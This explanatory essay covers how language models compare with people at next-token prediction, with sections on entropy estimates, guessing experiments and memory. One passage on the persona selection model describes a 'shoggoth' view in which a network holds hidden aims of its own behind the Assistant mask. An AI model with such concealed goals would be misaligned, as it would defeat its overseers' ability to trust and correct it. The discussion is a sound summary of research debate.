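# Language models as superhuman next-token predictors and holders of pooled knowledge

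## What it means for a model to exceed the people it learned from

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers make one by running a neural network over an enormous amount of writing, mostly by people, including books, news articles, code and arguments on web forums. At each point the network predicts what comes next, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers towards values that would have given a better prediction. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chat assistants run on models of this kind that their makers have trained further.

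Language models learn from text written by people, so many conclude that the ability of the smartest writers will tend to be a ceiling for the model. AGI Friday's newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes this argument as common and disputes it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, also disputed it in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, though he granted that on the surface a system that learns to predict what people do "can only copy people".

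According to one argument, a language model can't do better than the people it learned from, because training rewards agreement with the text. A model that agreed perfectly would produce writing indistinguishable from the writing in its training set, so its best work would only match the best work of the people who wrote it. If asked for the cure to a disease that no doctor can cure, it would most likely produce the sort of thing people have already written about that disease. In a harsher version of the argument, the model blends its sources and performs near the level of the average writer.

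In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, asks whether the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet is limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. He argues that it is not, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Judging either answer requires a measure of prediction and a clear idea of who or what is supposed to exceed the writers.

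### Tokens and the scores for predicting them

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens. Next-token prediction means assigning every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

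In this simplified example, each word and the full stop in "The soup was too salty." is a single token. A predictor (a person or a program) sees "The soup" and predicts the other four tokens one at a time, learning the correct token after each prediction. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Text so far | Predictor's first choice | Token that came next | Probability given to that token | Surprise |
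| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The soup | was (1/2) | was | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| The soup was | delicious (1/8) | too | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| The soup was too | hot (1/2) | salty | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| The soup was too salty | full stop (1/2) | full stop | 1/2 | 1 bit |

Top-1 accuracy is how often the predictor's first choice is the token that came next. Here it is two out of four, or 50%. The score does not depend on how sure the predictor was.

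Loss is a predictor's average surprise per token, and lower is better. The surprise at a token that the predictor gave probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. If a predictor gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2, its loss would be (1 + 4 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 2 bits. Perplexity is two to the power of the loss in bits, here 2² = 4, so the predictor was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

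Two predictors can have the same top-1 accuracy but different losses and perplexities. A second predictor could make the same first choices throughout but give "hot" a probability of 0.9 and "salty" only 1/64. Its surprise at "salty" would be 6 bits instead of 2. Its top-1 accuracy would still be 50%, but its loss would rise to 3 bits and its perplexity to 8.

Because loss penalizes false confidence, it is a fair thing to train on. Suppose that, in texts like this one, "too" is followed by "hot" half the time, "salty" a quarter of the time, and "cold" and "thick" an eighth of the time each. A predictor that gives exactly those probabilities has an average surprise of ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. One that gives all four words equal probability averages 2 bits, and any other assignment also averages more than 1.75. The best strategy is therefore to give each token its true frequency.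 Even that leaves some loss, because the earlier text does not determine the next token. The remaining loss shrinks when the earlier text contains clues that the predictor can use. If the cook dropped the salt cellar into the pot on the previous page, for example, "salty" should get a probability far above a quarter.

Loss per token also depends on the size of the tokens. In the example, the four surprises add up to 8 bits over 15 characters, counting the spaces and the full stop, which is 2 bits per token or about 0.53 bits per character. The total for a passage stays the same however one divides it up, so comparing a person who guesses letters with a model that predicts tokens requires a common unit.

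### Base models and assistants

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe the stages of training in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an account of what AI assistants are. They call the first stage "pre-training", in which the network only predicts documents. A model that has been through only this stage is a base model. The documents are varied, so predicting them takes a range of abilities. To predict the worked solution that follows "What is 347 × 28?", a network needs some version of the procedure for multiplying, and to predict the moves in records of many different chess games, it needs the rules of chess.

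A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question, as in a list, rather than with an answer. Developers can still get a rough assistant out of it by formatting the input as a dialogue between a human and a helpful assistant and letting the model write the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues give the example of Askell and others, who in 2021 put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The model is still continuing text, but the dialogue makes a helpful reply the probable continuation.

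Post-training is later training that turns a base model into an assistant or improves it at chosen tasks. Developers adjust the network to make replies they prefer more probable and replies they dislike less probable. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever described one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use human judgements to train a reward function, a program that scores replies. The reward function then automatically scores texts that the model itself has produced, which serve as the data for this stage.

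The belief in a human ceiling assumes that models learn from human writing. One reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that by 2024 the question had become academic, because developers were adding synthetic data and other kinds of training to every model. That is a fair description of commercial models, but the question still matters because people disagree about what post-training does. According to Marks and colleagues, some developers think it mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. For example, a base model may be able to write excellent code but usually write mediocre code, because mediocre code is often the more probable continuation. Post-training would then change which of the two it produces. If post-training does nothing more than this, the base model had already gained all of the assistant's abilities by learning to predict text that mostly came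 from people. If post-training also teaches new abilities, it could let models exceed human authors by a means other than prediction. Marks and colleagues say that the extent to which the first view holds is very poorly understood.

### Author, model and character

In one example, Marks and colleagues give a base model the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. The model produced that continuation, not David or anyone who wrote the training data. An author here is a person who wrote part of the training text, and the model is the trained network. A character is the speaker or actor whose words and deeds the model produces, such as David, or Barack Obama when someone asks for an Obama speech. The story also seems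 to come from a writer with a taste for office intrigue. Marks and colleagues call this figure the implicit author, though no such person exists.

The idea that a language model is distinct from its characters owes much to the writer Janus, who in September 2022 proposed regarding such models as simulators. Scott Alexander explained the proposal on his blog Astral Codex Ten in January 2023. He compares the model to physics, which governs all events alike. The model determines how a text unfolds, and it will continue the lines of George Washington or Darth Vader equally well. Alexander considers the assistant one more character, which the model plays nearly all the time because human raters reward it for helpful, harmless and honest replies. Marks and colleagues, who list Janus among their predecessors and do not present the idea as new, describe a similar process in their "persona selection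 model". Pre-training teaches the network many characters, and post-training selects and refines the one users meet as the Assistant.

The distinction helps in judging a model's ability, because a character's mistakes can have different causes. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, may have believed it too, or may have chosen the number as part of a coded message. The mistake shows a limit of the author's knowledge only if the author believed it. Marks and colleagues also describe a model that can play both Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. When the model is asked about the 2024 Olympics while playing Bob, it says "I don't know", which is honest for Bob even though the model has the information and can give it as Alice.

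Alexander relays a third-hand story from Janus about a user who got a stupid answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The story suggests that the first reply was not the best the model could produce. It doesn't show whether the second was beyond what any human author could have written, so it doesn't settle whether human ability is a ceiling for language models. A character can evidently be less able than the model behind it, but it is much harder to say how far prompting for a smarter character can improve the answers.

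Yudkowsky criticizes the simulator view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* and insists on the word "predictor". He compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to predict and act out his errors without being prone to them herself. He thinks predicting people is a different and harder task than being one, so he would be surprised if a network that got good at it thought the way people do. Several commenters replied that this argument shows much more about the training task than about the trained network, and they seem right. Alexander makes a similar distinction in a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Similarly, the fact that prediction shaped a network reveals little about the steps inside it.

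Researchers also disagree about whether the character accounts for everything an assistant does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine and any aims belong to the characters. The "router" view falls between these two and holds that post-training may create a simple mechanism that pursues a goal none of the characters has by choosing among them. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their own account is. The dispute matters a great deal for whether an assistant can be trusted, but less for its ability, since all of these views allow that the character may be less capable than the network producing it.

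### Three things that "exceed" can mean

A model exceeds people at prediction if it has lower loss or higher top-1 accuracy than they do on the same text, given the same preceding context. This claim is about the model, not any character it writes. The people in the comparison are readers guessing at someone else's text, because an author already has the next word in mind.

A model exceeds people at a skill if the answers, translations, proofs or chess moves it produces when playing some character are better than theirs by the task's own measure of success. The claim has to specify which people. Anyone who has studied Portuguese can translate it better than the typical adult, but beating a professional translator is much harder, and the belief that models cannot exceed the people they learned from usually concerns the very best of them. Being better than people at prediction does not guarantee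 being better at a skill. A model might predict a beginner's chess blunders better than any grandmaster could, and still blunder when it plays as the beginner. A system can also be better at a skill without being better at prediction, since ordinary chess programs beat every human player but cannot assign a probability to a sentence.

Breadth is the number of fields in which a person or model performs at the level of a human specialist. A model exceeds people in breadth when it reaches that level in more fields than any one person does, even if it isn't superhuman in any of them. Suppose three authors, a chemist, a lawyer and a historian, each score 9 out of 10 in their own field and 3 in the other two, and that a score of 8 marks a specialist. If the model plays a character that scores 8 in all three fields, the character is worse than the best author in each field, but it is a specialist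 in three fields while each author is a specialist in one. The three authors together would still outscore it in every field. The count also depends on how finely the fields are divided and which test decides who is a specialist, so a number for breadth means little without both.

Someone can therefore believe that the best human chemist will always beat the model at chemistry, and the best lawyer at law, and still expect one character to do what no single author could, because of its breadth. That character can answer questions in both fields, but whether it gains anything more from knowing both depends on whether it can combine them.

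## How well people and models predict the next token

Researchers asked people to predict text decades before programs could do it well. The early experiments used letters and were meant to measure the English language, but each also produced a score for human prediction. Only a few studies, all recent, have compared people and language models on the same text in the same units.

### Guessing letters

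The entropy of English is the average number of bits per letter that the most efficient encoding would need. It is also the loss of a perfect predictor, one that gives every letter its true probability. Claude Shannon estimated it in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Using tables of letter frequencies, he calculated that a predictor needs 4.14 bits per letter if it knows only how common each letter is, 3.56 if it also sees the previous letter, and about 3.3 if it sees the previous two. He had no tables for longer stretches, so he used people as predictors, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous knowledge of its statistics.

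The subject saw the text so far and guessed the next character, which could be any of 26 letters or a space. In the simplest version, Shannon revealed the answer after a single guess. On one passage of 129 characters, the subject got 89 right, or 69%. Most of the errors came at the start of a word or syllable, where the text could continue in several ways. In a fuller version, the subject kept guessing until they were right, and Shannon counted the guesses for each character. On a passage of 102 characters, the subject needed one guess for 79, two for 8 and three for 3. Only 8 took more than five.

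To turn guesses into bits, Shannon imagined giving his list of numbers to an exact copy of the subject. The copy would make the same guesses in the same order, so a 5 on the list would mean that its fifth guess was right. The copy could therefore rebuild the whole passage. This means the list contains the same information as the text, and it is much easier to analyse because most of its entries are 1s.

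The list doesn't show how sure the subject was of each guess, so it gives a range for the entropy instead of a single value. For example, a subject might find 80% of the characters on the first guess, 10% on the second and 10% on the third. Those tallies would result if every character were an 80/10/10 choice, which gives 0.92 bits per character, or if 70% of the characters were certain and the other 30% were three-way ties, which gives 0.3 × log₂3, or 0.48 bits. Shannon proved that the entropy lies between these two extremes for a subject who always guesses the most likely character first. If qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses, the upper limit is the sum of qᵢ·log₂(1/qᵢ) and the lower limit is the sum of i·(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁)·log₂i.

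In his main experiment, Shannon took 100 samples of fifteen characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and let the subject consult frequency tables and a dictionary. In a similar test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters of text and guessed 80 out of 100 characters correctly on the first try. From these results, Shannon calculated an entropy of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 bits for blind guessing among 27 characters.

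These numbers rest on very little text. The upper limit should never rise with more context, but Shannon's went from 2.2 bits with five known letters up to 2.8 with six, then down to 1.8 with seven, and he acknowledged considerable sampling error. The proof of the lower limit also assumes that people guess in the best order, which they don't always do, though rough calculations persuaded him that the limit was safe anyway. The text was fairly easy too, since he found that people generally scored worse on newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry than on ordinary literary English. Researchers who later repeated the game with paid online workers collected 172,954 guesses and arrived at 1.22 bits per character. They warned that small samples can make the estimate too low, and that a reliable one may need about a thousand guesses at each length of context, ten times what Shannon had.

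Matt Mahoney tested the method on a simple letter-predicting network, whose true loss he could calculate, using the text of *Alice in Wonderland*. With five letters of context, the formulas put the network's loss between 1.30 and 2.32 bits, and its actual loss was 1.97, about two-thirds of the way up the range. With one letter of context, the actual loss was 86% of the way up. If the same held for people, their range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits would suggest a loss of roughly 1.1 or 1.2. This is only suggestive, because the network did not model words or grammar.

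### Betting on letters

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had subjects bet on the next character, which reveals how confident they are. Debowski (2018) describes the rules in a lecture on the history of these estimates. The subject starts with one unit of money and divides all of it among the 27 characters. The bet on the correct character pays 27 for 1, and the subject loses the rest. The subject then bets the new total in the same way on each following character.

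A subject who spreads the money evenly keeps the same total, because the 1/27 bet on the right character comes back 27-fold. One who always puts half on the right character multiplies the total by 13.5 each time. If the subject has S units after n characters, the estimate is log₂27 − (1/n)·log₂S bits per character. This gives 4.75 bits for the first subject and exactly 1 bit for the second.

The result is the same quantity as a model's loss, calculated from shares of money staked instead of probabilities. In the long run, a subject does best by betting on each character in proportion to its true probability, for the same reason that a model does best by reporting true frequencies. Anyone who misjudges the probabilities ends up with less money and a higher estimate, so the method gives an upper limit on the entropy. The estimate depends on both a person's knowledge of English and their skill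 at turning it into probabilities, so someone who reads well but bets badly will get a poor score.

Cover and King used the Jefferson biography again. Debowski and *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) both give their estimate as 1.25 bits per character, while *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (Guerrero, 2009) gives it as 1.25 to 1.35. The estimate comes from the bets of a committee. Pooling tends to cancel individual mistakes, so a typical subject betting alone would probably have done worse.

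### Estimates from programs

For decades, programs scored worse than the people in these experiments, although on other texts. In the early 1990s, a program that predicted each word from the previous two, trained on 583 million words, reached 1.75 bits per character on a varied collection of American writing. Guerrero lists 1.46 bits for Teahan and Cleary's data compression method and 1.77 for a method that looks for matching strings. His own estimate, from counting blocks of characters in 21 literary works, is 1.58. His method fails for long blocks because most of them occur only once in a book. After roughly ten characters, his calculated entropy for the next character drops below zero, which is impossible for a real entropy.

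In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) replaced the human guesser with language models. They fed real text to four models, recorded the surprise at each correct token and converted the average into bits per character. The models were OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.2 1B from Meta, Qwen3 8B from Alibaba, and one they trained themselves. A predictor's loss can't be below the entropy, so a model's loss is also an upper limit on it.

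On ordinary web pages, the models' loss was within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits once they had seen 100 characters. It kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off, whereas Shannon thought the entropy was close to its final value after about 100. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues also tested the models on poetry, where the loss was clearly higher and did seem to level off.

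At 100 characters, a loss inside that range doesn't show whether the models are better than, equal to or worse than a good human guesser. The texts also differ, since the web pages contained 93 different characters, including capitals and punctuation, and the guessing game used only 27. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. People may also guess better after reading several pages, but the human experiments never used contexts that long, so Scheibner and colleagues had no human scores to compare with the models' at 10,000 characters.

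### The human perplexity of 12

An often-cited comparison would put people far ahead of models, with a perplexity of about 12 on English against 20.5 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traces the comparison to a 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro, who took the 12 from *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen and others, 2017).

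The 2017 study based that number on people's ratings of sentences, not on their predictions. People rated each sentence from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), and Shen and others scored each source of sentences by dividing its number of 3s by its number of 0s. They plotted the scores of several language models against the models' perplexities, fitted a cubic curve, and extended it far past the best model to estimate a perplexity for people. That model was a small network of a type that developers have since largely replaced. A cubic curve can bend steeply outside the points it was fitted to, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure mainly for this reason. They also point out that the 12 and the 20.5 come from different collections of text, though they think this matters little.

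Another problem with inferring how well people predict from their ratings is that readers notice when a sentence makes no sense, but a model can have a good loss and still write such sentences. The perplexity of 12 is at best what a model would need before readers took its sentences for human ones, if the curve held that far.

Cover and King's betting experiment offers a rough check on the perplexity of 12. That figure is per word, so it equals 3.6 bits per word. An English word has about 4.5 letters, by Shannon's count, plus a space, which makes this about 0.65 bits per character. The committee in the betting experiment achieved 1.25 bits per character, about twice as many, which would correspond to a perplexity of nearly 120 per word. The texts differ, and the committee may have bet badly, but it would be surprising if people's perplexity were a tenth of that implied by the pooled bets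 of subjects who were trying to win.

OpenAI gave another human figure, a perplexity of 1 to 2 on the LAMBADA test, compared with 3 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues found no source for the human figure and think it was probably an educated guess. LAMBADA also tests only words that readers have to work out from a broad stretch of the preceding text, so scores on it are weak evidence about ordinary prediction.

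### Guessing tokens

Top-1 accuracy is easier to measure in people than perplexity because it takes only one guess per token. Shlegeris and colleagues describe two earlier studies. In 1997, Owens and others had eight people fill in missing words, and they got 26% right, but they could see the words after the gap, so this was not next-token prediction. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), by Goldstein, Zada and others, is a closer precedent. On a podcast transcript, an ensemble of 50 people scored 28% and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, scored 36%. One podcast is a small sample of English, and speech differs from the writing that makes up most training data.

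Shlegeris and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, wanted to compare people and models on the kind of text that models train on. They built a website that showed a random segment of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, one token at a time. The player guessed the next token, saw the right answer, and moved on. The site accepted only tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary. The 60 players were staff or advisers of the laboratory or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total. The researchers left out the 6.3% of questions that no player could have got right, such as line breaks, which players had no way to enter.

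The players averaged 29%, and the 38 who gave at least 50 answers averaged 30%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with only 125 million parameters, did better than every player. The 56% is from the version of the paper that Shlegeris and colleagues revised after peer review in 2024. In the version they first posted online in 2022, GPT-3 scored 49%.

Guessing the next token is harder than guessing the next letter, which helps explain why a score of 29% is so far below the 80 letters out of 100 that Shannon's subject guessed. Most letters are easy to guess once the beginning of the word is known. In a token game, the player has to guess the whole word before seeing any of it, and letter guessers make most of their mistakes at the start of a word.

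The effect of practice is less clear than it could be because Shlegeris and colleagues give inconsistent practice times. They mention people who had practised "for more than an hour", seven players who each guessed over 500 tokens, "taking roughly 5 hours", and later people who had practised for 1–2 hours. Five hours for 500 tokens would be 36 seconds a guess, which seems slow, while one to two hours would be about 7 to 14 seconds. Whichever time is right, the seven scored between 26% and 32%, around the average for all players. Chance alone would produce about that spread among equally good players making 500 guesses each, so there is no sign that any of the seven was better than the others. The experiment shows that a few hours of play don't help much, but it can't show what a few hundred hours would do.

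The tokens themselves caused part of the players' trouble. GPT-2's vocabulary splits a rare name into several pieces, and few people could guess where the splits fall. A second comparison therefore used only whole-word tokens, the 62% of cases in which the right answer was a complete word with a new word after it. This narrowed the gap between people and models considerably, though the reason is uncertain. People may do better because they no longer have to deal with fragments, but the filter also favours them in other ways. It removes the cases that someone who always guesses whole words would get wrong, and it drops many rare proper nouns, on which a model's wide knowledge would help.

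The models might have seen the test text during training. GPT-Neo and the related GPT-J trained on the Pile, a large text collection that may include some of the OpenWebText pages. To check, Shlegeris and colleagues tested the models on passages from the Pile that they had trained on and on passages held back from training.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy, training text | Top-1 accuracy, held-back text | Perplexity, training text | Perplexity, held-back text |
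| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.1% | 48.3% | 22.8 | 29.3 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.5% | 54.7% | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 57.9% | 58.0% | 9.6 | 12.5 |

The models are no more accurate on their training passages than on held-back text, as we would expect them to be if they had memorized those passages. Perplexity is lower on the training text for all three models, which may reflect some memorization, but the held-back figures are very uncertain (29.3 ± 11.2 for the smallest model). Any such effect is too small to explain the models' lead of nearly thirty points over the players.

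### Comparing pairs of tokens

Developers train models on loss, not on top-1 accuracy, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to measure human perplexity. People can't write down a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, and asking them how probable the right token is would reveal the answer. The researchers instead showed players two candidates, one of which was the real next token, and asked how likely each was compared with the other.

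Ratios like these are enough to recover a probability. In the soup example from the previous section, "too" is followed by "hot" half the time, "salty" a quarter of the time, and "cold" and "thick" an eighth of the time each. Suppose the real next token is "salty" and a player with these beliefs compares every option with it. "Hot" is 2 times as likely as "salty", "salty" is 1 time as likely, and "cold" and "thick" are each half as likely. The ratios add up to 4, so the player gave "salty" a probability of one divided by 4. In general, the probability a player gave to the right token is one divided by the sum of the ratios over the whole vocabulary.

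The sum still has 50,000 terms, but nearly all of them are tiny. The study therefore used importance sampling, which means picking a few terms at random, with larger terms more likely to be picked, and correcting for that bias. A small language model, GPT-2-small with 117 million parameters, drew the alternative tokens. Each token's ratio was divided by the probability the model gave that token, and the average of the results estimates the full sum. If GPT-2-small's probabilities in the soup example matched the player's, every draw would give exactly 4 ("hot" gives 2 ÷ ½, "cold" gives ½ ÷ ⅛) and a single question would be enough. If it gave all four words a probability of ¼, they would give 8, 4, 2 and 2, which still average 4, but the estimate would need more questions. The estimate is steadier when the model's probabilities are closer to the player's.

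Drawing the alternative from a model creates its own problem, because a shrewd player knows that the model would produce a plausible wrong answer. Suppose the model's probabilities for the soup are perfect, with ½ for "hot" and ⅛ for "cold", and these are the two candidates. The probability that "hot" is the real word and "cold" is the model's draw is ½ × ⅛, and the probability of the reverse is ⅛ × ½. These are equal, so the player's best answer is 50%. But the experiment required the player's own comparison of the two words, which is 80% for "hot".

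The scoring rule is meant to bring out this second number. A player who gives candidate x the probability p earns the logarithm of p if x is the real token and the logarithm of 1 − p if it isn't, which is an ordinary way to reward honest probabilities. The rule then multiplies this reward by the model's probability for the real token. In the case of "hot" and "cold", the player weighs ½ × ⅛ × ½ for "hot" against ⅛ × ½ × ⅛ for "cold". The model's probabilities appear on both sides and cancel, leaving a ratio of 4 to 1, so the best answer is now 80%. The site simply told players to answer as if the wrong token came at random from the whole vocabulary. It also shifted the scores so that an answer of 50% earned nothing.

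The 54 participants earned $15 per set of 120 questions and answered each question by choosing one of eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%. Nineteen of them finished a set of 40 questions and eleven finished a set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons over 120 contexts of at most 120 tokens each. To combine the answers, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that all the participants had the same probabilities in mind. They tested language models with the same procedure, and in one version rounded the models' answers to the eleven choices that people had.

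People had a higher perplexity than GPT-2-small. The paper plots the human estimate on a chart without giving a number in the text, but it describes the gap between people and models as much larger than half a bit per token. A gap of half a bit multiplies perplexity by 1.4. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers dropped random halves of the players, and when they kept only the 84 contexts in which the right token was a whole word.

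The method makes people look better at prediction than they are, because its sum has rare, very large terms. Suppose a player thinks that "scalding" has a probability of ¼ and GPT-2-small gives it one in a thousand. Ten draws from GPT-2-small will include the word only about once in a hundred tries. Whenever it is missing, the sum is too small and the player gets credit for too high a probability on the right token. In a test on models of known loss, the method underestimated the loss by up to half a bit. But that test used about 40 draws per context, while the human data had about ten, and the error grows as the number of draws shrinks. The true human perplexity could therefore be well above the estimate.

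Other weaknesses make people look worse. Badly calibrated answers worsen a player's score severely. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and others may know which word is more likely without being able to say whether it is ten times or fifty times more likely. Players can't go below 1% even for a candidate they think is absurd, which treats it as one ninety-ninth as likely as the other. Shlegeris and colleagues measured the effect of this coarseness by rounding both the players' and the models' answers further. The models' perplexity rose a lot and the players' barely changed, which suggests that the players' answers carried little fine detail. Unfamiliar tokens also worsened the players' results here.

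Loss varies greatly from one token to the next, so with so few contexts the figure could be too high or too low. The contexts were also not fully independent, since 80 of the comparisons came from only eight texts, according to the version first posted online. It is hard to judge how the assumption that all players think alike affects the figure. Shlegeris and colleagues say that they have no good way to measure human perplexity precisely, and claim only reasonable evidence that it is high. The largest reservation concerns calibration, which the guessing game avoids because players did not have to give a number. They lost that game too, by a wide margin.

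### Objections to the contest

Some readers of the first version, posted on the Alignment Forum, complained that they kept getting spaces and punctuation wrong because they didn't know GPT-2's vocabulary. One suggested scoring whole words instead. Reviewers of the published version raised similar points, which led to the whole-word comparison. One author then wrote on the forum that poor handling of tokens had been a big reason for the players' results, and that the original claims had been slightly overstated. This author was no longer sure of the comparison with GPT-2-small in particular, but remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest base models used in practice to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B. The published discussion still concludes that people are worse than GPT-2-small. The author's later view seems safer, given how much the whole-word filter narrowed the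 gap.

Readers also objected that the players were beginners. People call a Go program superhuman by comparing it with the best players from a large population, who have trained for years, but nobody has trained for years at next-token prediction. One author replied that the best human would probably still lose to GPT-3, but was unsure about GPT-2. This reply is a guess, and the objection still holds for small models. To match GPT-3, a player would have to nearly double the average score of 29%, and the seven players with the most practice showed no movement toward that level. Some of the players were also staff and advisers of the laboratory, whom the paper describes as highly motivated, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the low scores.

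Models have also read far more text than any person could. Their memory for that text is probably part of why they predict better, but it doesn't change the scores. The difference in training would matter for comparing how much a brain and a network learn from each sentence, which neither experiment measures.

One critic argued that the comparison was unfair because the model gets the text directly, while a person has to read a screen, work out what counts as a token and operate a mouse. He suspected that the brain unconsciously predicts language about as well as current models, or better, because people read and write so well, and he thought that only recordings from inside the brain could settle the question. Another reader replied that a calculator is better than people at arithmetic even though it never has to read the numbers off a page. The critic may be right about the brain, but a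 prediction that a reader can't express doesn't help anyone who wants the next token, and the whole-word results suggest that the interface explains only part of the gap.

The last dispute was about the name of the task. One commenter thought a model should count as superhuman at modelling language only when judges could no longer tell its long texts from real ones. Shlegeris and colleagues answered that this was a question about writing quality, and that they had wanted to compare people and models on the task models train for. Another participant added that if the goal is to produce text exactly as people do, people are perfect at it by definition and no system could beat them. GPT-2 beat the 50 pooled people on the podcast transcript, although its writing is clearly worse than a person's. Shlegeris and colleagues explain this gap by saying that a writer needs to find only one sensible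 continuation, while a predictor has to cover all the plausible ones.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of either experiment with newer models, or with expert or long-trained players. GPT-3 is six years old, and accuracy in the check on the Pile rose from 48% to 58% as the models grew from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, so a current base model would very probably beat the players by more than GPT-3 did. A new experiment could give a different result if its players knew the vocabulary, practised for months and learned to bet well.

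## Why models predict better than people

The guessing experiments show that models predict text better than people do, but not why. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the advantage to memory. They argue that models retain far more of what they have read (long-term memory) and have exact access to the earlier words of the text they are predicting (short-term memory). Both are linguists who want to use language models to study how people read, so they see the advantage as a defect to remove.

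### Long-term memory

Suppose a sentence begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A reader who knows the answer can predict "Tupelo", but one who never learned it, or has forgotten it, can only guess which city comes next. A model has probably learned the fact in training and retained it.

Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12. Developers train models such as Meta's Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. At the child's rate, a person would reach about 500 million words by age 60, and the model would still have 30,000 times as many. Training text also contains a great deal of factual writing, such as Wikipedia articles, and models forget less of it than people do. Researchers have extracted long passages of training text from models word for word, and a model sometimes memorizes a passage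 after a handful of exposures.

Oh and Linzen illustrate how much more a language model knows than an average reader with a sentence in which the next word is the name Carrington. Llama 3 gives high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including Carrington. They compare its top five words with the five most common guesses of 41 people. Oh and Linzen expect the same advantage to extend beyond facts to idioms from many dialects and to famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which few people know by heart.

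The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. In one study that Oh and Linzen cite, some training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at matching how experts in those subjects read, but too much made the match worse, as if the models had become better predictors than the experts. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence for both causes "observational and preliminary". They propose timing readers on sentences about real people and places, and separately asking them which of the facts they already knew.

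### Short-term memory

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes each word by taking a weighted average of its representations of the words before it. The weights can favour a word from thousands of words back as easily as the previous one, and the stored representations don't fade. If a novel mentions a minor character and returns to him many pages later, the model can still look up the first mention, while a person may have forgotten it.

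*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) measured this difference directly. The researchers took five passages of 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories and showed each one two to four times in a row. A hundred online participants saw the words one at a time, for 400 milliseconds each. Roughly every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the previous ten words, and the participant had ten seconds to type the next one. The researchers gave the same texts to GPT-2 Small, which they had adjusted to predict whole words.

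On the first showing, GPT-2 and the participants were about equally accurate. In one passage, they also tended to get the same words right, with a correlation of 0.87 between their scores. From the second showing on, GPT-2 was nearly perfect, while people improved only modestly with each repetition. The correlation in that passage fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. The tie on the first showing fits the doubts about whether the smallest GPT-2 predicts better than people when the test uses whole words. At that size, the model's clear lead came from recalling the repeated passages.

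Vaidya and colleagues traced the recall to parts of the network called induction heads. When one passage reaches "farmhouse" for the second time, an induction head finds the first "farmhouse" and gives a large weight to the word that followed it, which the model then predicts. These heads appear from the sixth of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers onwards. The researchers added a bias to the sixth layer that favoured recent words and weakened with distance, much as human memory fades with time. They tuned the bias on people's answers for one passage, and the model's accuracy on the other four moved closer to people's. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the model's memory changed its lead over people. The model also became worse at predicting other text.

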